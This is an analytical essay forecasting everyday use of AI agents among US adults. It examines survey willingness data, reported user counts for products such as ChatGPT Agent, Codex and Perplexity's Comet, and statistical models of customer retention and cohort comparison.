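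Use outside work matters most for the main question. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 49% of adults who don't work used a large language model every week in May 2026, compared with 65% of all adults. Weekly use is therefore common even among people with no employer to pay for AI or require it, but this shows only that many people could easily start using an agent. In March, most people who had used AI in the past week had used it for only one or two quick tasks on their busiest day, which is much less than handing over tasks several days a week.

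### What people say they would hand over

A forecaster might use surveys of willingness to estimate how many of these people will go further. The 40% in Rijo's headline counts everyone who picked at least one task from a list, but no single task got more than about 12%. Booking a restaurant came first, followed by buying groceries at 11% and managing a smart home at 10%. Only 5% would let an agent buy a car.

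A total of this kind depends heavily on the length of the list. The three leading tasks would together account for 12% of adults if the same people chose all three, and 33% if nobody chose more than one. Adding a task can raise the total but never lower it, so a sponsor who wants a bigger number can list more tasks. The same applies to surveys of actual use. One in five workers told Epoch AI that AI had taken over a colleague's or contractor's task, but the survey listed roughly ten tasks, and the most common, analyzing data, accounted for only 7.1%.

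Willingness to use an agent probably also depends on whether the survey question mentions approval. People who picture an agent spending their money unsupervised are likely to answer differently from people who picture a confirmation screen. The main question counts agents that ask for approval, so surveys that don't mention approval probably understate how many people would accept such an agent.

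Some survey questions cover decisions too unlike everyday errands to help much. Rutgers found that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans or parole, while 34% would let it assist with hiring. This fits the general preference for keeping a human in charge, but people who object to an AI deciding whether they get a mortgage may still be happy for one to cancel their gym membership.

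Even well-worded questions about willingness predict behavior poorly. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. Intentions shifted by 0.66 standard deviations on average, but behavior by only 0.36. *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?* (Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta, 2007) found that stated intentions predict purchases better for existing products than for new ones, better over short periods than long ones, and better for trial than for total sales. A forecast of agent use in 2028 and 2029 faces all three problems, since it concerns a new product, a period of years and lasting use rather than trial.

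The share of adults who become everyday users of agents can be much smaller than the share willing to use them. Suppose 40% of adults are willing to hand over a task, half of them try an agent, 30% of those who try one are still using it a year later, and half of those remaining users use it at least three days a week. Everyday users would then make up 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 3% of adults. All of these rates except the 40% are invented. If the share of willing adults stayed at 40%, half of them would have to become everyday users for everyday use to reach 20% of adults.

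People change their minds, and skeptical answers may predict behavior no better than enthusiastic ones. In Pew's February survey, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, but chatbot use had risen by 16 points in a year and a half. Rutgers found that 48% of people who use AI every day are worried about it. In the Channel V Media survey, people who would give an agent a task outnumbered those who thought agents were a good idea by more than two to one. Many people use AI despite their misgivings, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that those who reject agents today will never use them.

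Pew's survey will soon allow a direct test of how well stated intentions predict use. Pew asked the 51% of adults who didn't use chatbots how likely they were to use one in the next 12 months. Of these, 4% said very or extremely likely and 16% said somewhat likely. If only the first group starts using them and no current user stops, the share of adults using chatbots will rise from 49% to 51% by February 2027. If both groups start, it will reach 59%. A higher figure would mean that many people who said they were unlikely to use one, or weren't sure, had started anyway.

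Pollsters could run a better test for agents by surveying the same people twice. Ipsos draws its samples from a standing panel, so it could ask members now which tasks they would hand over to an agent, then ask six months later which ones they had handed over. Even a few hundred answers would give forecasters a measured conversion rate to replace the invented ones above.

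## What happened to the agents launched so far

Based on the surveys, roughly 1% to 3% of US adults were everyday users of agents in mid-2026. The companies that run the agents could give a much better figure because their servers log every task, but they publish only a few selected numbers. The products' records are still worth reviewing one by one, partly because they include the clearest case so far of an agent losing its users.

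### ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent to subscribers in July 2025. It worked in a virtual browser, and people could ask it to build a financial model or buy the ingredients for a dinner party. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the agent peaked at four million weekly paying users around its launch and dropped below one million a few months later. Both figures come from one unnamed person with knowledge of the project. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* repeats The Information's figures without independent confirmation.

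The agent's four million users were about 11% of the 35 million people who were paying for ChatGPT and using it weekly at the time. OpenAI had wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use the agent, and it reportedly missed that goal. The goal probably applied to all 680 million weekly users, so meeting it would have required 68 million people, and the agent reached only 0.6%. Subscribers made up about 5% of weekly users, so OpenAI could have met the goal only by opening the agent to free users. If the goal applied to subscribers instead, the agent met it around launch and then fell far short.

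The number of weekly users fell by at least 75%, from four million to under one million. The number of launch users who stayed may be lower still, because some of the autumn users may have been new. A weekly count also leaves out most occasional users, but use was low even with a generous allowance for them. Unless the number of subscribers had shrunk, fewer than 3% of them used the agent in a given week, although they were already paying for it.

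According to the same unnamed person, people weren't sure what to use a general-purpose browser agent for. The Decoder adds that some subscribers didn't know the agent existed, and that it had problems with speed, reliability and security. OpenAI turned to narrower agents such as Shopping Research, which recommends products, and halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents to $1.4 billion. The lower forecast is consistent with a steep decline, though it covered more than this one product.

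ChatGPT Agent is a single case, and it ran on much weaker models than the agents of late 2026. But it shows that a large group of paying customers can try an agent and mostly stop using it within months, even at no extra cost.

### Codex and ChatGPT Work

OpenAI's coding agent Codex, released in April 2025, has done much better. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI added ChatGPT Work, which carries out longer tasks across a person's apps and files and produces work such as spreadsheets and slide decks. The company now reports the two together.

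董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* reports that the head of engineering for Codex said it had fewer than one million weekly users in February. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put the number at more than five million at the start of June. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) reported ten million for the two products in July, and IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reported more than 35 million at the end of September. All of these numbers come from OpenAI.

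| Date in 2026 | Reported users | Products in the count |
|---|---|---|
| February | Under 1 million | Codex |
| End of May | 5 million | Codex |
| 12 July | 6 million | Codex, or both (reports differ) |
| 16 July | 9 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| By 21 July | 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| 29 September | Over 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |

The table mixes two different counts. The total grew by one million in the six weeks to 12 July and by three million in the next four days. OpenAI had just released a new model, GPT-5.6, launched ChatGPT Work and folded the separate Codex app into ChatGPT's desktop app. Existing ChatGPT users could then be added to the total by trying a new mode. 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) objects that OpenAI's July posts did not say what a person had to do, or over what period, to count as "active". It also says outsiders can't tell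 how many of the new users were ChatGPT users trying the feature for the first time.

OpenAI also relaxed its usage limits as it passed each milestone, which 字母榜 likens to a continuous sale on computing power. This probably affected the amount of work more than the number of users, because anyone who hits a limit has already been active that week. But news of the resets may have brought back some lapsed users.

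OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts its total audience at 1.2 billion weekly users. The 35 million who used Codex and ChatGPT Work in September were therefore about 2.9% of that audience, roughly five times ChatGPT Agent's share at its peak. None of them can have come because of dots, which launched the same day. According to 赛博禅心's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), Codex, ChatGPT Work and dots all run on the same harness, and OpenAI could easily start counting them as one product. Future totals may therefore be harder to interpret, since combining the counts would raise the total even if nobody's habits changed.

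#### What OpenAI's own study found

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's internal records to examine who uses Codex and for what. All six authors worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors. The paper compares people on personal plans (including free ones), people on business plans, and OpenAI's own staff. Automated classifiers labeled the requests, so no researcher had to read anyone's messages.

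The number of weekly users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. The table shows how unevenly that growth was spread. Its figures cover periods ending around 11 June. A token is a small unit of text that models process.

| | Personal plans | Business plans | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
| Codex's share of all tokens written by Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
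| Weekly Codex users who used a saved workflow or add-on ("skill") | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |
| Weekly Codex users who never ran two tasks at once | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

People on personal plans were much less likely to use Codex than people on business plans. Those who did use it were almost as likely as business users to use skills, and slightly more likely to run several tasks at once, so the two groups differ mostly in whether people start using Codex at all.

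The contrast between 17.3% and under 1% also exaggerates how much more attractive Codex is at work, because every business account is paid for and most personal accounts are free. If subscribers still made up about 5% of users, as in July 2025, and every personal user of Codex were a subscriber, nearly a fifth of subscribers could have used Codex in the month measured, about the same share as on business plans. The real share is surely lower, because free users also had access to Codex. Johnston and colleagues didn't separate free and paid personal plans in their main results, so we don't know how much of the gap would remain among paid accounts.

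People with personal plans also don't necessarily use Codex for personal tasks. Johnston and colleagues sorted Codex users by their most frequent kind of request into developers, other knowledge workers and personal users, who used it for things like hobbies, finances and education. Developers made up much of the audience even on personal plans, so the share of people using Codex to run their private lives must have been well below 1%.

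The share using any OpenAI agent could have been higher. In the week before 11 June, ChatGPT called at least one outside tool in 21.9% of its turns, compared with 60.3% for Codex. Many of the ChatGPT cases were probably plain web searches, which don't count as delegation. But ChatGPT has so many more users that even if only a small share of them delegated tasks, those tasks could outnumber the personal tasks in Codex.

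OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters, who don't write software for a living, hardly used Codex in January. By early April it produced about 20% of their output, and a month later about 75%, the fastest change in the study. They had unlimited use, training sessions and colleagues who built the product. Few households have anything similar, so this is better evidence of how agents might spread through a determined company than among the public.

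Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* that every metric in the study comes from OpenAI, including a 137-fold rise in use by people who aren't developers. The multiple is so large mostly because the starting number was small. OpenAI said in June that knowledge workers made up about 20% of Codex's five million users, or about one million people. If their number had grown 137-fold since the previous August, it would have started at only about 7,000.

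The share of personal users who sent Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person an hour or more rose from 35% in December to 70% in May. For tasks of eight hours or more, it rose from 2% to 26%. This could be a sign of lasting use, as people may well have learned to trust Codex with bigger jobs. But each month's figure covers only people who were active that month, so it would also rise if people with only small jobs stopped using Codex. Retention figures by cohort would separate these explanations, but the study's main text doesn't include them.

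### Perplexity's Comet and Computer

Perplexity, a company best known for its AI search engine, has published more about ordinary uses of agents. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) studied Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent. One lead author was at Harvard and the others worked at Perplexity. Their data cover millions of people and hundreds of millions of queries between Comet's launch on 9 July 2025 and 22 October. To find out what people used the agent for, they classified every agent query from a random sample of 100,000 agent users.

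They counted a query as an agent query only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as a mailbox or calendar, so a web search alone didn't count. They also removed the sample queries that Comet shows to new users.

By this measure, 55% of agent queries were personal, 30% were for work and 16% were for education. This is the best evidence that people will use agents in private life, but there are reasons to discount it. The study excluded all enterprise users, which lowers the share of work queries. The classifier matched hand-checked labels for a query's context only 83% of the time. Many of the queries also wouldn't count toward the main question, which leaves out answers and drafts. The most common task was help with course exercises, at 9.4% of all agent queries. Product searches made up 6.4% and summaries of product information 5.2%, but no form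 of buying was among the ten most common tasks.

The paper also reports that use was "sticky", meaning that a person's next agent query tended to be on the same topic as the one before. Productivity, learning and careers were the stickiest topics, and travel was the least sticky. This measure doesn't show whether people returned the next month. Two queries about the same spreadsheet, sent a minute apart, count as stickiness, and someone who sent one query and never came back doesn't lower the result, because there is no second query to compare.

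A comparison of first queries with all queries has a similar problem. Productivity, learning and career topics made up a larger share of all queries than of users' first queries. This could be because users moved from planning trips to managing documents as they got to know the agent, or because people who came to plan a trip left after one or two requests while people who came to edit documents kept going.

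The closest thing to evidence on retention is that people who got access on 9 July sent nine times as many agent queries per person as those who got access on 2 October. But the early group had 106 days to send them, and the late group had only 21. If everyone started on their first possible day, the early group's daily rate was only about 1.8 times as high. If the early users had all stopped after three weeks, they would have had to use the agent very heavily in that time to produce the ninefold gap, so at least some of them probably carried on. However, the early group were Perplexity's top-tier subscribers and people from a waiting list, who are likely to be unusually keen.

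Perplexity released its next agent, Computer, in February 2026 for longer tasks. In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) compared it with the company's search product, using cases where the same person had sent nearly the same opening request to both. Computer worked by itself for 26 minutes per session, against 33 seconds for search. The comparison used 10,000 matched pairs from 8,357 people, collected over 90 days, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents*.

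The matched requests are better read as people trying one task in two products than as people returning to the same task. People averaged 1.2 pairs each, so few can have done this regularly, and the matching doesn't show whether anyone used Computer again afterwards.

The measure of satisfaction doesn't help much either. The researchers counted a user as dissatisfied if their next message repeated the request, corrected the answer, reported an error or tried again, which happened after 1.3% of Computer queries and 2.9% of search queries. PPC Land notes that this counts a person who accepts a flawed result as satisfied. It presumably also counts someone who closes the window in annoyance and cancels their subscription, although a study of retention would need to identify such people. The users were also disproportionately power users and paying subscribers, as the researchers acknowledge.

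In March 2026 a federal court blocked Perplexity's Comet agents from the password-protected part of Amazon, and Perplexity appealed. Amazon had accounted for 3.5% of all agent queries in the 2025 study, more than any other shop, so data from before the ruling may overstate how much shopping Comet's agents could do afterwards.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is the only one of these agents that became famous without a large company behind it. Peter Steinberger first published it as Warelay on 24 November 2025. By January it was called Clawdbot, but Anthropic complained that the name was too close to Claude. It became Moltbot and then, three days later, OpenClaw. That same week, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which brought OpenClaw a lot of publicity.

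On 2 March 2026 the project had 247,000 stars on GitHub and 47,700 forks, which are copies of the code that people make so they can change it. These numbers measure attention, though news coverage often treats them as a measure of popularity. A star is like a bookmark that anyone with a GitHub account can add with a click, without installing the software. Few people remove their star when they lose interest, so the total keeps rising even if most users leave.

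Star counts can also leave out real users. People can install OpenClaw without a GitHub account, and the Chinese companies Tencent and Z.ai have announced services built on it, whose customers don't need to see the code. Because OpenClaw runs on its owners' machines, there is no central login system that could be used to count users. The companies whose models it calls probably see enough of its traffic to estimate the number of users fairly well, but they would miss anyone who runs a model at home.

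Later events suggest that interest outlasted the craze, at least among businesses and programmers. Steinberger announced in February that he was joining OpenAI and that a nonprofit foundation would look after the project. Small firms and freelancers have used OpenClaw to research possible customers and update their sales records. China's government restricted its use in state agencies and banks in March, while several local governments tried to build an industry around it. By May, Microsoft was testing its own version internally. Version 2.0, released on 30 August, was easier to install and had a redesigned interface, but it left many security problems unsolved.

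None of this shows how many households use OpenClaw. One of its maintainers warned that people who can't run a command line shouldn't use it, which rules out most adults. It is also hard to install, so the people who use it tend to be determined. Even if someone measured their retention, it would probably be higher than retention for an agent that comes with a phone.

### Work, software and private life

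Among these products, those for software development and other computer work have grown most strongly. The clearest collapse was a general-purpose agent sold to consumers. This pattern could reflect what companies choose to publish, so we should check that before relying on it.

The contrast between Codex's growth and ChatGPT Agent's decline may partly reflect how the figures became public. OpenAI executives announced each new million users for Codex while the numbers were rising, but the public learned of ChatGPT Agent's decline from a leak. If reporters had found no source inside the company, the public record would show almost only growth. Leaks are also biased, because the collapse of a famous product makes a better story than an agent that a modest number of people keep using.

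The study of Codex is less exposed to this problem because it applies one counting rule to different groups in the same month. OpenAI also had no obvious reason to publish a figure as unflattering as under 1% for personal plans. But it was trying to win business customers, and a paper showing heavy use in organizations would help. More importantly, Codex began as a tool for programmers, so we would expect it to be more common at work, as accounting software is, even if people loved using agents at home.

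Comet provides better evidence about personal use, because people could use its agent for anything they do in a browser, and most of their queries were personal. The evidence that people use agents more at work is therefore fairly good for OpenAI's products but doesn't extend to every agent. The evidence that agents last longer at work is weaker, since none of these studies reports how many people came back. Codex grew from ten million users in July to 35 million in September, but OpenAI could have lost all of July's users and still reached that total by persuading 3% of its weekly audience to try the product.

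Johnston and colleagues had the data to calculate retention but gave no rates in their main text. This is only slight evidence that retention is poor, because companies have other reasons to withhold figures from rivals and investors. As an example with invented figures, suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that Codex retains its users well, and that the company would publish retention 30% of the time if it were good and 5% of the time if it were poor. After seeing no figure, the forecaster should lower the 50% to 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.95) = 42%.

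A fuller test would also cover Anthropic's Cowork, Google's always-on assistant Gemini Spark, Amazon's Alexa+ and Chinese assistants such as Doubao. Alexa+ would be especially informative because people mostly talk to it at home and few employers require it. Chinese assistants matter too, because Stein found that research on agent use concentrates on US-based platforms and includes little on Chinese ones. If many people in China regularly use household assistants, the apparent low use of agents in private life could be specific to the American products researchers have studied.

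The company figures allow a rough check on the survey estimate for the United States. If 15% to 40% of the 35 million people using Codex and ChatGPT Work in September were American adults, then 5 to 14 million people, or 2% to 5% of American adults, were using either product at least once a week for any purpose. If a quarter of them gave it personal tasks on three or more days a week, everyday users of OpenAI's two products would make up about 0.5% to 1.3% of adults. Both assumptions are guesses, and a quarter is probably generous for products that people use mainly for work. Dots and agents from other companies would add to the total. Even so, the result fits the lower half of the 1% to 3% range better than the upper half.

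## Projecting how many users stay

When a company publishes an agent's retention by cohort, the figures will probably cover only a few months, but the main question is about late 2028 and late 2029. A forecaster will have to extrapolate far beyond the data, and the result will depend heavily on the type of curve they choose.

### Survival and the hazard of leaving

A retention curve plots the share of a cohort still using a product against the time since they started. Statisticians call this share the survival function, S(t). The hazard of leaving is the share of users who remain at the start of a period but leave during it. It equals 1 − S(t)/S(t−1), which is the churn rate for one cohort.

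The hazard for the invented agent in the opening section was 60% in the first month, 37.5% in the second (15 of the remaining 40), 20% in the third and zero after that.

Hazards usually fall over time in this way. People may be growing attached to the product, especially if it remembers their preferences, but a cohort's hazard can fall even if no individual becomes less likely to leave. In *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, Vaupel and Yashin (1985) give an example with two groups whose hazards never change. One group, which makes up 80% of the cohort at first, leaves at a rate of 6% per period, and the other leaves at 1%. The rate for the whole cohort starts at 5% and falls to 3.7% after 25 periods and 1.4% after 75, because the people more likely to leave tend to go first.

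Falling churn is therefore weak evidence that an agent's memory keeps people using it. OpenAI could test whether it does by switching memory off for a random sample of new users and comparing the share of each group that remained a year later.

### The shifted-beta-geometric model

Fader and Hardie (2007) turned this sorting effect into a forecasting formula in *How to Project Customer Retention*. In their model, each customer tosses a coin at the end of every period and leaves if it lands heads. Each customer keeps the same coin, but some coins land heads more often than others. The chance of heads varies across customers according to a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b. The average chance of leaving in the first period is a/(a + b). If a and b are both large, customers all have similar chances of leaving. If both are well below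 1, most customers either leave almost at once or stay for a very long time.

Let r(t) be the share of those still there after t − 1 periods who also stay through period t. Fader and Hardie call this the retention rate, and in their model it is

r(t) = (b + t − 1)/(a + b + t − 1).

Survival is the product of these rates, S(t) = r(1) × r(2) × … × r(t). Each period adds one to both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so r(t) keeps rising towards 100%.

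The simplest case is a = b = 1, where every chance of leaving from 0 to 100% is equally common. The retention rates are then 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Multiplying the first t rates gives S(t) = 1/(t + 1), so a quarter of the cohort remains after three periods and 7.7% after twelve. Someone who saw half the cohort leave in the first period and assumed a constant churn of 50% would predict 12.5% after three periods and 0.02% after twelve. In a cohort of 100,000, they would expect 24 users to remain after twelve periods, instead of about 7,700.

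Under this model, the answer to the main question also depends on how long people have been using agents by late 2028. With monthly periods and a = b = 1, only 7.7% of people who have just started will still be users a year later. Among people who have already stayed for a year, S(24)/S(12) = 13/25, or 52%, will stay for another. Everyday use of 20% would therefore be much less likely to last if a burst of newcomers had pushed it to that level just before the first survey than if it had built up over two years.

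Fader and Hardie tested the model on two groups of customers, "regular" and "high-end", at an unnamed subscription business. They fitted it to seven years of renewals and predicted how many customers would remain after twelve years. The predictions were 2% too high for the regular customers and 4% too high for the high-end ones (about 41% predicted, 39.4% actual). Ordinary curves fitted to the same high-end data did far worse. A straight line was 81% too low, and an exponential curve, which assumes constant churn, was 30% too low. A quadratic curve fitted the first seven years almost perfectly, but its prediction for year twelve was 92% too high. A curve that closely fits the early months of an agent's retention can therefore still forecast badly.

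The model was less accurate with less data. Fader, Hardie and colleagues (2018), in *"How to Project Customer Retention" Revisited*, refitted it using only the first four renewals. Their fitted values imply that 16% of the regular customers would remain after twelve years, close to the actual 17%, but that only 31% of the high-end customers would, against an actual 39%. The high-end projection was too low because those customers' renewal rate dipped from 86.9% the first time to 85.5% the second, and in this model the rate can only rise.

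Adding a third number, which lets each person's chance of leaving change over time, fixed the forecast. It also suggested that individual high-end customers became more likely to leave the longer they stayed, even as the group's overall renewal rate rose. Regular customers showed no clear change. A dip is quite plausible for the first users of dots, because OpenAI didn't count the use of dots against their allowances in the first month.

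### Telling a plateau from a slow decline

In the basic model, retention never fully levels off, because everyone who remains has some chance of leaving. A true plateau requires some users who never leave. The basic model's curve and a true plateau can look the same for months. The figures in the table are invented, and the plateau there comes from a cohort in which a quarter of users never leave and everyone else has a two-thirds chance of leaving each month.

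| Months since start | Plateau | Slow decline, a = b = 1 | Slow decline, a = b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 36.4% |
| 3 | 27.8% | 25.0% | 29.5% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 20.0% | 25.3% |
| 6 | 25.1% | 14.3% | 20.2% |
| 12 | 25.0% | 7.7% | 13.6% |
| 24 | 25.0% | 4.0% | 9.1% |

After two months, a forecaster could not tell the first two columns apart. The third column stays within about three points of the plateau through month five. If a researcher followed 200 people, the standard error on a share near 25% would be about three points. The five-point gap at month six could therefore still be due to chance, but the 11-point gap at month twelve would be clear. A forecaster with a sample this size needs about a year of monthly figures, although a company with data on millions of accounts would need fewer months.

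Dividing retention at twice a given age by retention at that age helps distinguish a plateau from a slow decline. The ratio approaches 1 on a plateau. In the basic model it settles near 2 to the power of −a, which is one half when a is 1 and about two-thirds when a is 0.6. Fader and Hardie's regular customers were still in a slow decline, since 26.2% remained after six years and 17.3% after twelve, a ratio of 0.66. That decline would look flat on most charts because they were losing only about one percentage point a year by the end.

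Figures from Duke University's health system show how hard it is to project how many users will stay. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports retention for Scout, an AI tool that clinicians use to search patient records. Scout is a work tool rather than a personal agent, but the agent companies have not published such figures. Retention was 59.8% after one month, 54.3% after two, 47.5% after three and 45.9% after six. The small drop between months three and six could be a plateau, but a slow decline with a = 0.15 and b = 0.22 also comes within about two points of all four figures, and it falls to 40% by month twelve. Only 342 people had started early enough to count towards the six-month figure, and many of them had worked with Scout's developers before, so they were probably keener than later users.

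### Splitting use into trial and repeat

Consumer researchers faced a similar problem with new groceries, whose early sales mix first purchases with repeat ones. In *Use of Consumer Panels for Brand-Share Prediction*, Parfitt and Collins (1967) predicted the eventual market share of new brands from the continuous purchase records of a British household panel. Their method multiplies three numbers: the share of buyers who ever try the brand, the brand's share of those people's later purchases in the category, and how much they buy compared with the average buyer. The equivalent for agents would multiply the share of adults who try one, the share of those who still use it, and the share of those remaining who use it at least three days a week.

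In this invented example, a fad and a lasting product each attract 500,000 new users in month 1, 300,000 in month 2, 150,000 in month 3, 50,000 in month 4, and none after that. Retention follows the basic model with b = 1 for both, but a is 2 for the fad and 0.5 for the lasting product. Figures are in thousands.

| Month | People who have ever tried it | Active users, fad | Active users, lasting product |
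|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 800 | 467 | 633 |
| 3 | 950 | 333 | 617 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 67 | 402 |
| 12 | 1,000 | 15 | 268 |

The number of people who have tried the product is the same in both cases throughout, so download totals couldn't distinguish them, and neither could active users in month 1. Even the lasting product loses more than half its peak audience by month 12, which a newspaper might well report as a collapse, so the speed of the fall is more informative than its size. By month 6, the fad is down 87% and the lasting product is down 37%. ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost at least 75% within a few months, which is much closer to the fad.

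At month 12, 27% of the people who tried the lasting product are active. Even if all of them were everyday users, about three-quarters of US adults would have to try the product for everyday use to reach the main question's threshold of 20%.

Early repeat use can also mislead. Fader, Hardie and Huang (2004), in *A Dynamic Changepoint Model for New Product Sales Forecasting*, used purchase records from 2,799 panelists in a year-long market test of a new juice drink. A standard model fitted to the first 26 weeks tracked sales well for that period, but its forecast of total sales by week 52 was 23% too high. The model assumed that buyers would keep their early habits, but many bought less often or stopped.

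Simply separating trial from repeat purchases wouldn't fully solve this. Fader and colleagues point out that some people try a product several times before settling into a habit, so a second purchase doesn't prove that they have adopted it. Early triers also tend to be heavy buyers of similar products, and may come back more often than later ones. The model Fader and colleagues propose therefore lets people change how often they buy after each purchase, and these changes become rarer as people gain experience. This is a reason to give little weight to repeat use of an agent in the first few weeks, when people are still finding out which tasks it can do.

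### Comparing cohorts while the product changes

All of these projections assume that the product stays roughly the same, and for agents this is the assumption most likely to be wrong. Dots, for example, gained several new abilities in their first ten weeks. If such changes improve the agent, people who started in October will have started with a worse product than people who start next spring, so the October group's retention will underestimate how many of the later users stay.

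The usual remedy is to compare successive cohorts at the same age. In this invented example, a company releases a major upgrade in September.

| Cohort | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40% | 25% | 18% | 19% |
| April | 42% | 27% | 24% | |
| July | 41% | 33% | | |
| October | 55% | | | |

In the first column, retention barely changes from one cohort to the next until the October cohort, the first to start after the upgrade. The last figures for the January, April and July cohorts also date from October, and all three are higher than expected from the earlier pattern. The January cohort even grew, which can only happen if some people came back.

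Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate how much of the October cohort will remain after six months. The January cohort's 18% doesn't reflect the upgrade. Applying that cohort's losses to the October cohort's 55% gives 55% × (25/40) × (18/25) = 25%. Using the most recent losses instead gives 55% × (33/41) × (24/27) = 39%, but the recent figures include lapsed users who returned for the upgrade, perhaps only to look at it. I trust the 25% most, though even that could be too high.

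An upgrade often works by keeping half-hearted users a little longer. Vaupel and Yashin show that when fewer people leave early, the hazard can rise later because more of those who were always likely to leave are still there. In an invented cohort of 50 casual and 50 committed users, an upgrade cuts the casual users' chance of leaving in the first month from 80% to 40%. With or without the upgrade, casual users have a 50% chance of leaving in each later month, and committed users have a 10% chance every month. The share of remaining users who stay through month two is 74% with the upgrade and 83% without it, although the upgrade has made nobody more likely to leave. The share of the original cohort that remains after two months, S(t), still rises from about 46% to 56%, so comparing cohorts by S(t) is safer than comparing them by their latest churn.

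Cohorts also differ in who joins. At Duke, retention after one month rose from 54.3% for people who started using Scout in March to 75.0% for those who started in June. A better product may explain some of the rise, but the way people heard about Scout was also changing, with word of mouth driving most of the growth from April. The June cohort had only 92 people, so its retention figure has a margin of error of about nine points. For dots, changes in who joins probably lower retention. The Plus subscribers who got access in December pay less than the first users and may be less keen, so retention could fall between the October and December cohorts even if dots improved. The fairest comparison would be between people on the same plan.

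A third trap is that newer cohorts have had less time to show they will stay. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) measured the time between the first and last actions of 15,082 accounts on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. The average fell from 85 hours for the earliest cohort to 0.7 hours for the latest. But an account that appeared an hour before the data ended could not have a measured time of more than an hour, however long it stayed active afterward. Forecasters could avoid this problem by comparing the share of each cohort still active after 24 hours, leaving out accounts that appeared less than 24 hours before the data ended.

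The newest cohorts are the most relevant and have the least data. As a compromise between pooling all cohorts and fitting each one separately, Fader and Hardie suggest letting a and b vary across cohorts around a common average. A cohort's estimates then stay close to the average after one month of data but can move away from it after a year.

### Lapsed users who return

The basic model was designed for subscriptions, where a company knows when a customer has left. People can stop using an agent without canceling anything, and dots come with a ChatGPT plan that many would keep anyway. Someone who hasn't used the agent for six weeks may have given up on it, or may just have had nothing to delegate.

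Researchers count users who pause and return in different ways, which changes the retention curve. Suppose someone uses an agent in months 1, 4 and 8. Yeh and colleagues count people only in the months they were active, so this person would count in just those three months. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which follows users of AI models for twelve weeks, counts people as retained in a given week if they are active in that week or any later one. A similar monthly rule would count this person in every month through month 8. This way of counting makes retention look worse at the end of the curve than in the middle, because people who pause in the final weeks have no later week in which to reappear.

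*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft engineers, uses a stricter and much earlier test, which requires activity on at least 5 of the first 14 days. That frequency is close to the main question's three days a week, but the test measures whether users have formed a habit rather than whether they keep it.

Returning users can sustain a product even if hardly anyone uses it continuously. *Assessor Model for Simulated Test Markets*, from the Wolfram Demonstrations Project, gives an example from a trial-and-repeat model for groceries. Each period, 30% of a new brand's current buyers switch away, and 25% of those who have tried it but now buy another brand switch back. The brand's share among people who have tried it settles at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.30) ≈ 45%, even though individuals keep switching. A survival curve that treated every departure as final would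 fall towards zero.

Lapsed users of agents may soon far outnumber current ones. Suppose that 10 million people have tried an agent, 1 million still use it, and an upgrade brings back a tenth of the other 9 million (all invented figures). Active users would almost double, to 1.9 million. If only a quarter of those who returned were still using the agent three months later, the remaining gain would be 225,000 users. A forecaster should therefore track returning users as a separate cohort, starting from the date they return. Counting them as newcomers would overstate how many people are trying agents for the first time, and leaving them in their original cohorts would make old retention curves jump.

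### Tasks that arise once a month

Companies often summarize loyalty by dividing daily active users by monthly active users, which gives the average share of days in the month on which a monthly user is active. The ratio works reasonably well for messaging apps, which most people have a reason to open every day. But many of the tasks suited to an agent, such as disputing a bill or renewing a prescription, come up only about once a month. Someone who has one such task a month and always gives it to an agent is as loyal as possible, yet is active on only about 3% of days.

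Gaining loyal users can therefore lower the ratio. If a million people use an agent on 15 days a month, the ratio is 50%. If the agent keeps all of them and gains another million who use it once a month and never leave, the ratio drops to 27%.

The ratio also doesn't show how use is distributed. A ratio of 20% could mean that everyone uses the agent six days a month, in which case hardly anyone would regularly reach three days a week and the agent would add almost nothing toward the main question's 20% threshold. It could also mean that 17% use it every day and the rest once a month, in which case about a sixth of its monthly users would count toward the threshold.

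Monthly counts also understate retention when suitable tasks are infrequent. If such tasks arrive at random, once a month on average, the chance that none arrives in a given month is e⁻¹, or 37%. More than a third of users who give the agent every such task would therefore appear to have lapsed. Over three months the chance falls to e⁻³, or 5%, so quarterly retention is a better measure for these tasks.

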